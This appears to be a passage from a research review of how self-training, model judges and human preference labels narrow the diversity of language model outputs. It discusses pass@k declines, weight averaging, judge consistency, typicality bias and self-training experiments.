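In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found this divergence in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They fine-tuned the models for ten passes over 30,000 worked solutions to rephrased problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They estimated pass@k from 100 attempts at each test problem. Pass@1 improved throughout training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined. They chart the declines but don't give exact values.

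These solutions came from the MetaMath dataset. No judge compared answers at this stage, so imitation alone was enough to lower pass@k. The models learned from their own solutions only in the reinforcement learning that followed, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Pass@1 rose again, but pass@k sometimes fell further at larger k. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper on the same work, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) report that neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored pass@k.

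Their explanation starts from each question's own success rate $\rho_x$. The average pass@k over all questions satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k]\;\le\;1-\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho_x]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho_x)\Big)^{k/2}.$$

Training lowers the average error $\mathbb{E}[1-\rho_x]$, which raises this limit, but it also increases the variance between questions, which lowers it. In Gemma's results, the success rates moved towards 0 and 1 as fine-tuning went on, as in the example. The formula gives pass@2 exactly, but for larger $k$ the limit can be far above the true value. In the example, the limit for pass@16 drops only from 99.7 to 99.6 percent, while the true value drops to 50 percent. The formula therefore shows the two opposing effects, but it can't be used to predict how far pass@$k$ will fall.

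Success rates become extreme when a model settles on one answer to each question, whether right or wrong. Dang and colleagues measured this on GSM8K and found that Gemma was converging on a single line of reasoning for each problem as fine-tuning continued. Its final answers and sequences of arithmetic operations became less varied, and the embeddings of its solutions became more alike.

Repeated answers waste attempts. With ordinary sampling, Gemma's best pass@4 on GSM8K at any point in fine-tuning was 67 percent. It would have been 83 percent if the four attempts had been the model's four most probable distinct final answers. The model could therefore still produce many correct answers that ordinary sampling rarely reached.

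The effect was weaker in a larger model. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and coding, with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Diversity decreased, but pass@16 and pass@32 still improved, although more slowly than before, while pass@1 rose at a steady rate.

### Wrong answers discarded, correct ones lost

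A fall in diversity is welcome if the model loses only mistakes. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, split evenly between two methods, and the rest are split evenly among five different mistakes. The effective number of different answers is 6.3, calculated as a Vendi Score that treats the seven kinds of answer as completely dissimilar. The number falls to 2 if training removes the mistakes and keeps both methods, and to 1 if it also removes one method. Most of this fall comes from removing mistakes and is harmless. Losing a correct method is harmful, but pass@k cannot detect it, because a model needs only one correct method for a perfect score.

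In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) distinguished the two by measuring correct and incorrect answers separately. They first fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the solutions in each dataset. In every later round, they had the current model write 50 answers to each training question and marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer. One version of the loop fine-tuned on the correct answers, another used DPO with correct answers as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected, and a third alternated between these methods.

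Accuracy improved with all three methods. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's pass@1 was 61.8 percent after the initial fine-tuning and peaked at 68.9 percent with repeated fine-tuning, 71.0 percent with repeated DPO and 72.8 percent when the two were alternated. Accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

Diversity fell over the rounds in all three versions, among both correct and incorrect answers. Wu and colleagues measured diversity by distinct n-grams, embedding distance and, for mathematics, the share of equations that were different. They present the results for Mistral-7B as charts. Repeated DPO kept slightly more semantic diversity than repeated fine-tuning.

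The loop probably did reduce the variety of correct solutions, although part of the measured fall could be an artefact. As accuracy rises, the pool of correct answers grows, which by itself lowers the share of different equations. But embedding distance, which does not depend on pool size, also fell. The share of different equations also fell among incorrect answers, even though their pool shrank, which should have raised it.

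In the idealised loop of Ferbach and colleagues, a correctness check would have preserved the variety among correct answers, but when samples are limited, chance can favour one correct answer over another. Dang and colleagues analyse a model that chooses among several equally good actions and one bad one. Each time the model draws a good action, the reinforcement learning algorithm makes that action more likely and the others less likely. With two good actions at 50 percent each and a step size of 0.2, a single draw shifts them to 55 and 45 percent, so the next draw is more likely to repeat the first. According to their theorem, the model ends up always choosing the same good action if training includes no penalty for drift from the starting model. In their analysis of REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type, adding the penalty keeps the good actions in their starting proportions,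 so training never makes them more varied.

Rejection sampling has a similar element of chance. Suppose each round keeps $n$ correct solutions to a question, and the retrained model uses each method in the same proportion as they do. The probability that two new solutions use different methods is then multiplied, on average, by $1-1/n$ each round. With 30 solutions per round, this probability halves in about 20 rounds.

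That is too slow to explain a clear loss within a few rounds. Fine-tuning itself probably contributes, since it made Gemma's solutions less diverse even without a judge. Lambert recommends fine-tuning on randomly picked answers as a control, which would show how much of the loss comes from selection, but all three of Wu and colleagues' loops select answers by correctness.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether the later models had learned to solve new problems. They collected the test problems that a later model solved and the initially fine-tuned model did not when each gave its single most likely answer. When allowed up to 64 attempts, the initial model solved nearly all of them. Lucky guesses may explain this on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, but are much less likely to explain it on open-ended mathematics. The rounds had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers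 that it could already produce.

### Averaging a model with its earlier self

Dang and colleagues recovered much of the lost pass@k with a method called WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022 for a different purpose. It averages the parameters of two versions of a model:

$$w=\tfrac12\,w_{\text{early}}+\tfrac12\,w_{\text{late}}.$$

In the main experiments, the early version was the model after one pass through the fine-tuning data. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH problems, it scored 5 to 7 percent better than the late version when a majority vote or a reward model chose the final answer from many attempts. Reinforcement learning starting from the averaged model also raised pass@1 with less data.

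Raising the sampling temperature did not achieve this. It made Gemma's answers more varied and its success rates less extreme, but it lowered average accuracy, and pass@k never matched that of the final averaged model. Averaging weights resembles Meta's reuse of old answers, since both bring back something from an earlier stage of training. Dang and colleagues leave open whether averaging works equally well for larger models. Their pass@k results also cannot show whether it restored different correct methods or only kept the model from settling on wrong answers.

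### From correctness checkers to model judges

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a correctness check with model judges in the same training loop. Qwen-1.5 base models solved GSM8K problems, judged their own solutions as correct or incorrect, and were trained on those they had marked correct. The 7-billion-parameter model was initially 53.2 percent accurate, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this only to about 57 percent, so many wrong answers passed the filter.

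Over several rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. Pass@k no longer fell when Song and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with the true labels, but it fell again when they used the much larger Qwen-1.5-72B as the judge. They attribute the decline to questions on which the judge accepts a particular wrong answer, because training then concentrates the model's answers on it.

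The earlier example with two questions shows how this can happen. Suppose the model answers each question correctly 30 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The judge passes right answers twice as often as wrong ones on the first question, and half as often on the second. Each round therefore doubles the odds of a right answer on the first question and halves them on the second. After five rounds the success rates are 93 and 1 percent, so pass@1 across the two questions has risen from 30 to 47 percent, while pass@16 has fallen from 99.7 to about 60 percent. A perfect checker would have removed the wrong answers to both questions.

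The result with true labels is consistent with the losses that Wu and colleagues found with the same kind of label, because pass@k can hold steady while correct solutions become more alike. It is harder to reconcile with Dang and colleagues' finding that pass@k sometimes fell in reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. Their models were smaller and had already lost diversity during fine-tuning, and the training algorithm was different, so a correctness check may protect pass@k only under some conditions.

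The effect of selection also depends on how the model judge gives its verdict. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of judge, one that explained its reasoning before deciding and one that only gave a probability that the solution was correct. Selection by reasoned verdicts raised accuracy slightly on most questions. Selection by probabilities pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100% in a single round, and further selection gained almost nothing. On trivia questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, selection by the model's own probabilities changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in most cases.

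Song and colleagues told the judge to assess solutions by their final answer alone, except that it had to reject any solution without a set closing phrase. In the first round, the smaller models' accuracy rose by more than the selection could explain, because they had learned to present answers in the required form.

Judges of essays or advice have no final answer to check, so style makes up a larger part of what they score. Any consistent preference between two good answers then reduces variety further than chance alone would. Suppose a model uses two correct methods equally often, and the judge passes one of them 20 percent more often because it reads better. This preference alone would halve the probability that two solutions use different methods after about ten rounds, while chance alone would take about twenty rounds with 30 solutions kept. The loss of variety among good answers seen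 with correctness checkers therefore also applies to model judges, and is likely to happen faster. The stable pass@k that Song and colleagues saw with true labels can't be expected with a model judge, because it depended on wrong answers never passing.

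## Model judges and human annotators compared

Researchers have compared the quality of models trained on human labels and on model labels, but not the diversity of their output, so no one has directly measured whether model judges narrow output more than human annotators do. The indirect evidence is mixed. Model judges give more uniform verdicts than people, which should concentrate a model's answers faster. But human annotators also favour conventional text, so training on their labels can narrow output too.

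### Direct comparisons measured quality

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and model labels while changing little else. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judge answer pairs from datasets that people had already labeled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels, then used the same reinforcement learning algorithm with each.

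Human evaluators found models trained on AI feedback and on human feedback about equally good at summarization and helpful dialogue. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the AI-feedback model to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model in 71 percent of comparisons, and the human-feedback model to the SFT model in 73 percent. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. When evaluators compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they preferred the AI-feedback model 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on dialogue, and neither figure differed significantly from 50 percent. On a harmlessness task, they rated 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-feedback model and 64 percent for the SFT model.

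Lee and colleagues used three metrics: how often the AI labels matched human labels, win rates, and the share of harmless answers. None of these measures diversity. Suppose one model picks at random among ten equally good summaries of a post, while another always writes the same one of the ten. An evaluator who sees one summary from each will prefer each model half the time, even though the second has no per-prompt diversity.

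The AI labels in this experiment were also probabilities, so they could express a weaker preference than a plain choice of winner. PaLM 2 judged each pair of summaries in both orders, and Lee and colleagues averaged the two probabilities it gave each summary. If the judge gives 90 percent to whichever summary comes first, the average is 50 percent and the reward model learns no preference. A self-rewarding loop, by contrast, keeps only the best and worst answers and discards the size of the difference. Two pipelines with the same model judge could therefore reduce output diversity at different rates.

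*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared AI feedback with imitation of a strong model, without training on human feedback. In a popular training set, GPT-3.5 had written the example answers for SFT, while developers used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. Adding DPO on GPT-4's judgments raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most base models. But SFT on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better.

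Sharma and colleagues also evaluated their models by win rate, not diversity. Their result still matters for future comparisons, because pipelines with AI feedback and those with human feedback often differ in who wrote the example answers as well as in who judged. They also built each training pair from one answer by the teacher model and one by the model being trained, so DPO could shift the model towards the teacher's style as well as the judge's preferences. A fair test of diversity would have to use the same example answers and the same candidate answers for both kinds of judge.

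No known published study trains the same model once on human labels and once on model labels and reports a diversity metric for both versions.

### One consistent judge or a varied crowd

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models that would allow such a comparison. They started from a LLaMA 7B model after SFT, sampled pairs of its answers to 10,000 instructions, and labeled the pairs in three ways. Sixteen crowdworkers, chosen because they usually agreed with the researchers' own judgments, gave the human labels. GPT-4 with a single prompt served as a consistent model judge. For a simulated crowd, the researchers built 13 annotators from different language models, prompts and examples, and flipped a quarter of the resulting labels at random.

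Dubois and colleagues built the crowd of simulated annotators because a single GPT-4 prompt resembled people in its average verdict but varied less. The prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65 percent of the time, and another person did so 66 percent of the time. To measure variability, the researchers took three labels for the same pair of answers from one source, either people or GPT-4, and counted how often a further label from that source differed from the majority. Human labels differed 35 percent of the time and GPT-4 labels 10 percent.

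| Source of labels | Labels that differ from the source's own majority | Human win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowdworkers | 35% | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators, a quarter of labels flipped | 43% | 43% |
| None (SFT model) | – | 44% |

The win rates are against text-davinci-003, as judged by people. Training on the simulated crowd's labels did not improve the model, while training on GPT-4's consistent labels improved it about half as much as training on human labels.

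Dubois and colleagues wanted to reproduce over-optimization, in which a model's reward-model score keeps rising while the people or models evaluating its answers begin to rate them lower. This happened with human labels and with the simulated crowd, but not when the single GPT-4 prompt provided both the labels and the evaluation. They suggest that variable labels produce a less accurate reward model, which training can exploit. In further tests, over-optimization was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the random flips, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone.

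A model can over-optimize without losing diversity if it learns many different ways to earn undeserved reward. It can also lose diversity without over-optimizing if it settles on one excellent answer that every evaluator likes. The AlpacaFarm results on over-optimization therefore can't show whether the consistent judge narrowed the output more.

The formulas for reward models suggest that noisy labels should push a model less strongly towards the preferred answer than consistent ones, if nothing else in training compensates. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B in 90 percent of repeated readings. A Bradley–Terry reward model then gives A a score $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.2$ points higher. If random errors flip a quarter of the labels, A wins only 70 percent of the time and the difference shrinks to 0.85. With a drift penalty of $\beta=0.5$, one of the values that Kirk and colleagues tried,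 the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by 81 with the consistent labels and by 5.4 with the noisy ones.

Measuring the diversity of the three AlpacaFarm models would test this prediction. The metric would have to suit long answers, unlike those Kirk and colleagues used on AlpacaFarm models, and adjust for length. When Dubois and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, the average length rose from 278 to 570 characters.

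### How uniform the verdicts are

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of fiction, shows the sharpest contrast between people and a model judge. It used 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written from the same premise. One story came from a model trained to reason at length before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students of English or psychology read every pair. The judge, an ensemble of five prompted language model configurations, rated each story from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and narrative complexity.

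The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3 percent), while the students gave it 55.2 percent of their votes. These figures are not quite comparable, because the judge's is based on one pooled verdict per pair and the students' on individual votes, and pooling makes a group look more decisive. If each student had voted for the reasoning model independently with a probability of 55.2 percent, a majority of seven would have preferred it in about 61 percent of pairs, still far below the judge's 98.3 percent.

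Comparing the students with each judge configuration separately is fairer. On the individual qualities, each of the five configurations favoured the reasoning model in 87.4 to 98.8 percent of comparisons that did not end in a tie, while the students gave it 58.0 percent of their votes. Pooling would have widened the gap for the DeepSeek pairs, because the judge preferred R1 in 19 of 20 pairs and the students gave it only 42.9 percent of their votes.

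The students disagreed with one another almost as much as chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.070. One student preferred the reasoning model in 36.7 percent of pairs and another in 80 percent. The researchers conclude that the students weighed the qualities they rated differently. Careless reading seems an unlikely cause, because six of the seven students made overall choices that closely followed their ratings of at least one quality, and the students were unanimous on three pairs, sometimes for the reasoning model and sometimes against it.

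A reward model would learn very different scores from the two sets of verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single score difference of 0.21 points between the two kinds of story would reproduce the students' votes, while reproducing the ensemble's verdicts would take a difference of 4.1. With the soft selection among many candidates that Ferbach and colleagues describe, each round would multiply the odds of the favoured kind by 1.2 under the students' reward and by 59 under the ensemble's. Even the least one-sided configuration, at 87.4 percent, would multiply them by about 7.

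Part of this decisiveness comes from how the researchers turned ratings into verdicts. The reasoning models' stories scored only 0.41 points higher on average on the five-point scale, but they scored higher in nearly every pair, so they won nearly every verdict. Developers who build DPO pairs from a judge's ratings convert scores into winners the same way.

Each pair in the experiment contained stories by two different models, whereas a judge used in training usually compares several answers by one model. Those answers differ less from each other, and the judge may rank them less consistently. The study used only 20 premises and seven readers from one university.

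### Where judges and people agree

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) reports much closer agreement. Its judge, Gemma 3 12B, matched human labels 89.9 percent of the time, while human annotators matched one another 91.6 percent. The annotators recorded whether each of 100 stories followed its prompt and had an ending, along with its genre, tone and style, but they did not rank the stories with these labels. A judge can identify horror stories as reliably as people do and still prefer horror more consistently than people do.

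Pooling the human labels also favours the judge, because Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared it with the combined label, which is less noisy than any one person's. Suppose the correct label is either yes or no, and every rater independently gets it right 90 percent of the time. Two raters then agree 82 percent of the time, but a rater agrees with the majority of three others about 88 percent of the time. This may explain why the judge agreed with the combined label on genre, tone and style slightly more often than people agreed with one another (85.4 percent against 84.8). On the quality checks, where people agreed with one another more, the judge's rate was slightly lower than theirs (93.2 percent against 96.7).

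The same study shows that a model judge can make output more diverse when the reward favours variety. During training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten stories per prompt, and the judge labelled their genre, tone and style and listed the named characters and places. A story earned more reward if its labels and names were rarer among the ten, provided it met a minimum quality standard. The mean embedding distance between stories for the same prompt, measured as half the usual cosine distance, rose from 0.125 to 0.167. It reached 0.226 when the model was first given additional training on books, compared with 0.297 for human-written stories for the same prompts.

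The reward did not include embedding distance, so the increase did not just reflect the judge's agreement with its own labels. The improvement was uneven, since without the additional training on books, the share of possible tones appearing in each set of ten stories stayed at 60 percent.

### Judges that differ from one another

A developer could preserve some variety by rotating between model judges if the judges had different preferences. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, 2026) compared the preferences of four open models with those of researchers who had judged answers to scientific questions. Their main dataset contained 12,249 pairs of answers with citations. For each judge, they fitted a statistical model to estimate how much a feature changes an answer's chance of winning while other measured features stay fixed.

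People slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider mix of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in this mix raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 1.8 percentage points when people judged, and by 7.5, 5.2, 6.2 and 7.0 points when the judges were Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork. Content that the other answer lacked also affected all four model judges' choices more than people's. This does not mean the models favoured rare answers, since an answer can contain more unique content because it is more specific.

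The judges differed on other features. An increase of one standard deviation in the total number of citations made an answer 3.5 points less likely to be chosen by people and 12.8 points less likely to be chosen by Skywork, but had no significant effect on Gemma's or Qwen's choices. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, but length had almost no effect on the choices of Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge.

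Random variation in human votes could explain part of the difference in strength. Flipping a quarter of a judge's verdicts at random would halve each of these effects. But random variation could not explain why two judges strongly favoured longer answers when people showed no significant preference for them.

Rotating between Skywork and Gemma might therefore preserve variety in length, but Wei and Zhang's result about correlated rewards implies that it probably wouldn't preserve variety in features that both reward. Rewording the instructions to a single judge changes even less. At least 97 percent of the judges' decisions stayed the same when Hou and colleagues told them not to be swayed by length, and at least 84 percent did when the judges were asked to reason step by step first.

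### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why annotators disagree. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two human preference datasets and sorted them by cause. Three of the researchers then checked the categories on new examples. Annotators often differed over how long an answer should be and how it should be organised. They also disagreed when the answers suited users with different backgrounds or goals, when the choice came down to personal taste, and when an answer refused the request. In some of the refusal cases, both answers refused and differed only in how they did so.

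A model's answers to one prompt can also vary in length, organisation and taste. If human annotators split 55 to 45 in favour of giving advice as a list, training on their labels shifts the model only weakly towards lists, while training on the choices of a model judge that always favours lists shifts it strongly. Disagreement among annotators slows the loss of prose answers but doesn't prevent it when their labels are pooled.

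Developers can reproduce some of this disagreement in a model judge by showing it how particular people decide. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either answer or declare themselves neutral. The researchers gave language models up to eight of one annotator's past judgments and asked them to predict that person's other verdicts. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same judge without examples. Adding the annotator's spoken explanations produced the largest gains. Records of how the annotator had moved through the task on screen were easier to collect but often lowered accuracy.

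If simulated annotators each chose some of the answers alone, the process would resemble the loop with alternating rewards that Falahati and colleagues analysed. But annotators further from the consensus tended to be harder to simulate, so the minority tastes that most need representing may be reproduced least faithfully. He and colleagues tested only the accuracy of the simulated judgements and did not train a model on them.

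### Human preference for typical text

Human annotators disagree with one another, but they may also share preferences that narrow output. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that "typicality bias", a preference among annotators for familiar text, is pervasive in human preference data. The probability a base model gives a text is a rough measure of how typical the text is, since the model gives a higher probability to text that resembles what people usually write.

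The test used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human-rated answers, and the researchers found the same tendency in several other datasets, according to The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses*. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), summarising the finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, write that annotators tend to favour the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Some of this preference could be a reasonable judgment of quality, because clear, well-organised prose may be both more probable and better than an equally correct alternative.

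Even a weak preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose annotators value an answer at its quality $q$ plus a small constant $\alpha$ times its log-probability, and the SFT model gives answers roughly the same probabilities as the base model. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum of RLHF gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

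This is the same sharpening as in the self-rewarding loop that used log-probability as its reward. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 3, so if the answers in that example were equally good, their probabilities would change from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 88.5, 11.1 and 0.4 percent. More labels would not prevent this, because a perfectly accurate reward model would learn the same preference.

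A model judge would narrow output more than human annotators through this route if its $\alpha$ were larger than theirs. It might be larger because a language model could favour text that it would have been likely to write itself. The story study offers one piece of evidence against this. The reasoning models' stories were less predictable than the others to Llama 3.1 70B, a member of the judging ensemble, yet the ensemble preferred them almost every time. Familiarity therefore can't explain the ensemble's consistent preference in that comparison. But the two kinds of story differed in many ways, and a strong preference for some other feature could have outweighed a weaker one for familiar text. A direct test would be to have model judges label the HelpSteer pairs, then compare how strongly their choices and people's choices follow the base model's probabilities.

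Human judgments also differ from human writing as training data. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to survey questions and compared how often two independent answers to the same question matched in the models and among people. Before this training, matches were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as common in three of the models as among people. After training on enough human answers, all four models had a ratio close to 1. Annotators who choose between a model's answers can't add missing variety in this way, because they can only pick from what the model has already written.

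## Repeated self-training, and what the diversity metrics miss

Retraining a model on its own text might narrow its output even without a judge. Researchers have run several experiments that repeat this retraining without a preference judge, and these can serve as controls. The loss of diversity they measured ranges from almost none to nearly total, depending on how they sampled the training text and which metric they used.

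### Early loops without a preference judge

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small Meta model, to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. They trained the first model on human texts. They trained each of the next five only on its predecessor's output, starting each time from a fresh copy of the base model. The table gives scores in percent, computed over the outputs for all test prompts. Syntactic distance is the average difference between the sentences' parse trees, which show the grammatical dependencies between words.

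| Task | Measure | Human texts | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Distinct, 3-grams | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Syntactic distance | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Embedding distance (halved) | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Distinct, 3-grams | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Syntactic distance | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Embedding distance (halved) | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
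| Stories | Distinct, 3-grams | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Syntactic distance | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Embedding distance (halved) | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Wording became less varied in all three tasks, but embedding distance hardly changed. For stories, most of the drop in lexical diversity came before any self-training. Distinct fell by 26 points between the human texts and the first model, and by less than 6 over the next five models. Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity falls fastest in creative tasks. Syntactic distance supports this, but Distinct fell less for stories than for abstracts, by 13 percent compared with 39 percent between the first and sixth models.

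In another run on stories, Guo and colleagues used a classifier to score each text for grammatical acceptability and discarded the lowest-scoring 20 percent before each round. Lexical and syntactic diversity then fell considerably faster. This filter is the part of their experiments closest to a judge, but it compared texts written for different prompts instead of choosing between answers to the same prompt.

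Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 logical expressions that all evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)". They repeated the training for 50 generations and measured diversity by edit distance, the share of tokens that must change to turn one expression into another. When each model learned only from the previous model's output, all samples were identical by generation 39. When the data accumulated and a tenth of each new batch was fresh, diversity fell by 22 percent over the 50 generations.

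The expressions also became more accurate without any checker. About a fifth of the first model's output was false, but by generation 6 all of it was true. The model had only drifted towards the most common kind of output, since a loop that started from false expressions ended with only false ones. Rising accuracy alongside falling diversity therefore does not prove that a judge caused the improvement.

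### How sampling settings change the loss

Briesch and colleagues sampled their training text at a temperature of 0.8, and Guo and colleagues used 0.3 to 0.7 with top-p truncation. Temperatures below 1 favour what the model already tends to write, so they also act as a selection rule. The effect compounds over rounds. If a model samples at 0.7 and learns the resulting proportions exactly each time, token probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent become about 88, 12 and 0.5 percent after three rounds.

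Srivastava's *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) measured this effect by training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on its own text for nine rounds at different temperatures. He sampled every finished model with the same settings. The table shows runs without top-p truncation. Perplexity here measures how badly the model predicts a novel it was not trained on.

| Temperature of the training text | Change in number of different words | Perplexity relative to the start |
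|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | 11.6 times |
| 0.90 | −87% | 7.8 times |
| 1.00 | −43% | 3.8 times |
| 1.10 | +85% | 8.1 times |
| 1.25 | +172% | 45.0 times |

Top-p truncation had a similar effect to a low temperature. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.8, the number of distinct words the model used fell by 95 percent. Retraining a model on its own text therefore does not reduce diversity by a fixed amount that can be subtracted from the loss in a judged loop. The control has to use the same model, training method and sampling settings as the judged loop.

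### A replayed random seed

Sampling software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, which researchers often fix to make experiments repeatable. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that fixing the seed can cause a rapid collapse in the diversity of wording. They had StableLM-2-1.6B continue short passages from Wikipedia and, in each of three rounds, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 continuations. The share of distinct 4-grams fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when every round used the same seed, but ended at 0.95 when each round used a new one.

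The cause lies in how vLLM, the software they used, handles a batch of requests. It draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If the whole batch has one seed, every request gets the same random numbers at the same step. A token with probability $p$ and random number $x$ then wins, on average over the other tokens' numbers, with probability

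$$w_x(p)=e^{-x(1-p)/p}.$$

Suppose a word has a probability of 10 percent and an unusually low number, 0.05. It wins 64 percent of the time, even in continuations of unrelated passages. If training on those continuations raises its probability to 30 percent and the same number is reused in the next round, it wins 89 percent of the time. A new number would not give the word this advantage.

Sharing a seed across requests and repeating it across rounds both matter. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed, the share of distinct 4-grams stayed above 0.99, even when each request reused its seed in the next round. With a shared, repeated seed, the share fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by the third round in seven models from five families, while separate seeds kept it at 0.98 or higher in all seven.

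Part of the measured loss came from sampling with a shared seed. With separate seeds, the third-round StableLM model's diversity score was 0.82 instead of 0.15. But 46 percent of its continuations still opened with the phrase that had appeared in every continuation under the shared seed, so training had also changed the model. Liu and Han tested two models at a temperature of 0.7, and neither lost diversity rapidly.

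They did not study judged loops, but the same fault could arise there. When several answers are requested together for one prompt, vLLM gives each a different seed, so a judge would still see different candidates. But the random numbers would be the same across prompts, and shared phrases could spread through the training data. A cross-prompt metric would then detect a common style that the judge had not caused.

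### More surface markers, fewer questions and passives

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) counted particular constructions instead of computing one diversity score. The study followed five models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, through eleven generations, counting the original model as the first. At each generation, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them.

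Liu chose 17 features in advance and gave each a depth from 0 to 3, the number of nested grammatical relations it requires. "However" has depth 0 because it can go almost anywhere in a sentence. A passive has depth 2, and a subjunctive such as "if she were here" has depth 3. The table shows how often GPT-2 used these features in the last generation compared with the first.

| Depth | Average change | Became more frequent | Became less frequent |
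|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25% | Connectives such as "however" (+126%), hedges such as "perhaps" (+44%), em-dashes (+29%) | Exclamation marks (−99%) |
| 1 | −10% | Regular past tense (+80%), "And" or "But" at the start of a sentence (+19%) | Colons (−65%), semicolons (−64%), quotation marks (−15%), coordination (−14%) |
| 2 | −47% | Adverbial clauses (+2%) | Question marks (−92%), parentheses (−57%), passives (−56%), irregular past tense (−52%), relative clauses (−28%) |
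| 3 | −53% | None | Subjunctives (−53%) |

In a control run, GPT-2 was trained on fresh human text for the same number of generations. The features changed little, and depth did not predict the direction of change, so fine-tuning alone does not produce the pattern.

Liu's subtitle, "deep syntax dies", fits GPT-2 better than the larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the depth-0 features more than quadrupled in frequency on average, while those at depth 2 fell by only 3 percent and subjunctives rose by 4 percent. In Pythia-1.4B, four of the six depth-2 features became more frequent, including question marks. Across all five models, deeper features tended to grow less or shrink more, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between depth and rate of decline. The correlation between a feature's initial frequency and its decline was only 0.23.

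Some of the depths are also debatable. "Walked" has depth 1 but "went" has depth 2, because irregular verbs clustered in embedded clauses in Liu's sample. Moving irregular verbs to depth 1 did not overturn the pooled result. All 32 prompts began statements, which discourages questions, but the correlation was slightly stronger with question and exclamation marks excluded.

By several common measures, GPT-2's output seemed to change in the opposite direction. Parse trees became 45 percent deeper, words became 25 percent longer, and the number of subordinate clauses per sentence rose from 1.86 to 2.48. In the last generation, 98 of every 100 consecutive words were distinct, up from 89 in the first. Liu attributes the deeper trees to longer chains of loosely joined phrases. This explanation does not fit the clause count well, because that count includes relative and adverbial clauses. Liu counted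 the 17 features per word, and longer sentences may contain more of these clauses even when the clauses are no more common per word.

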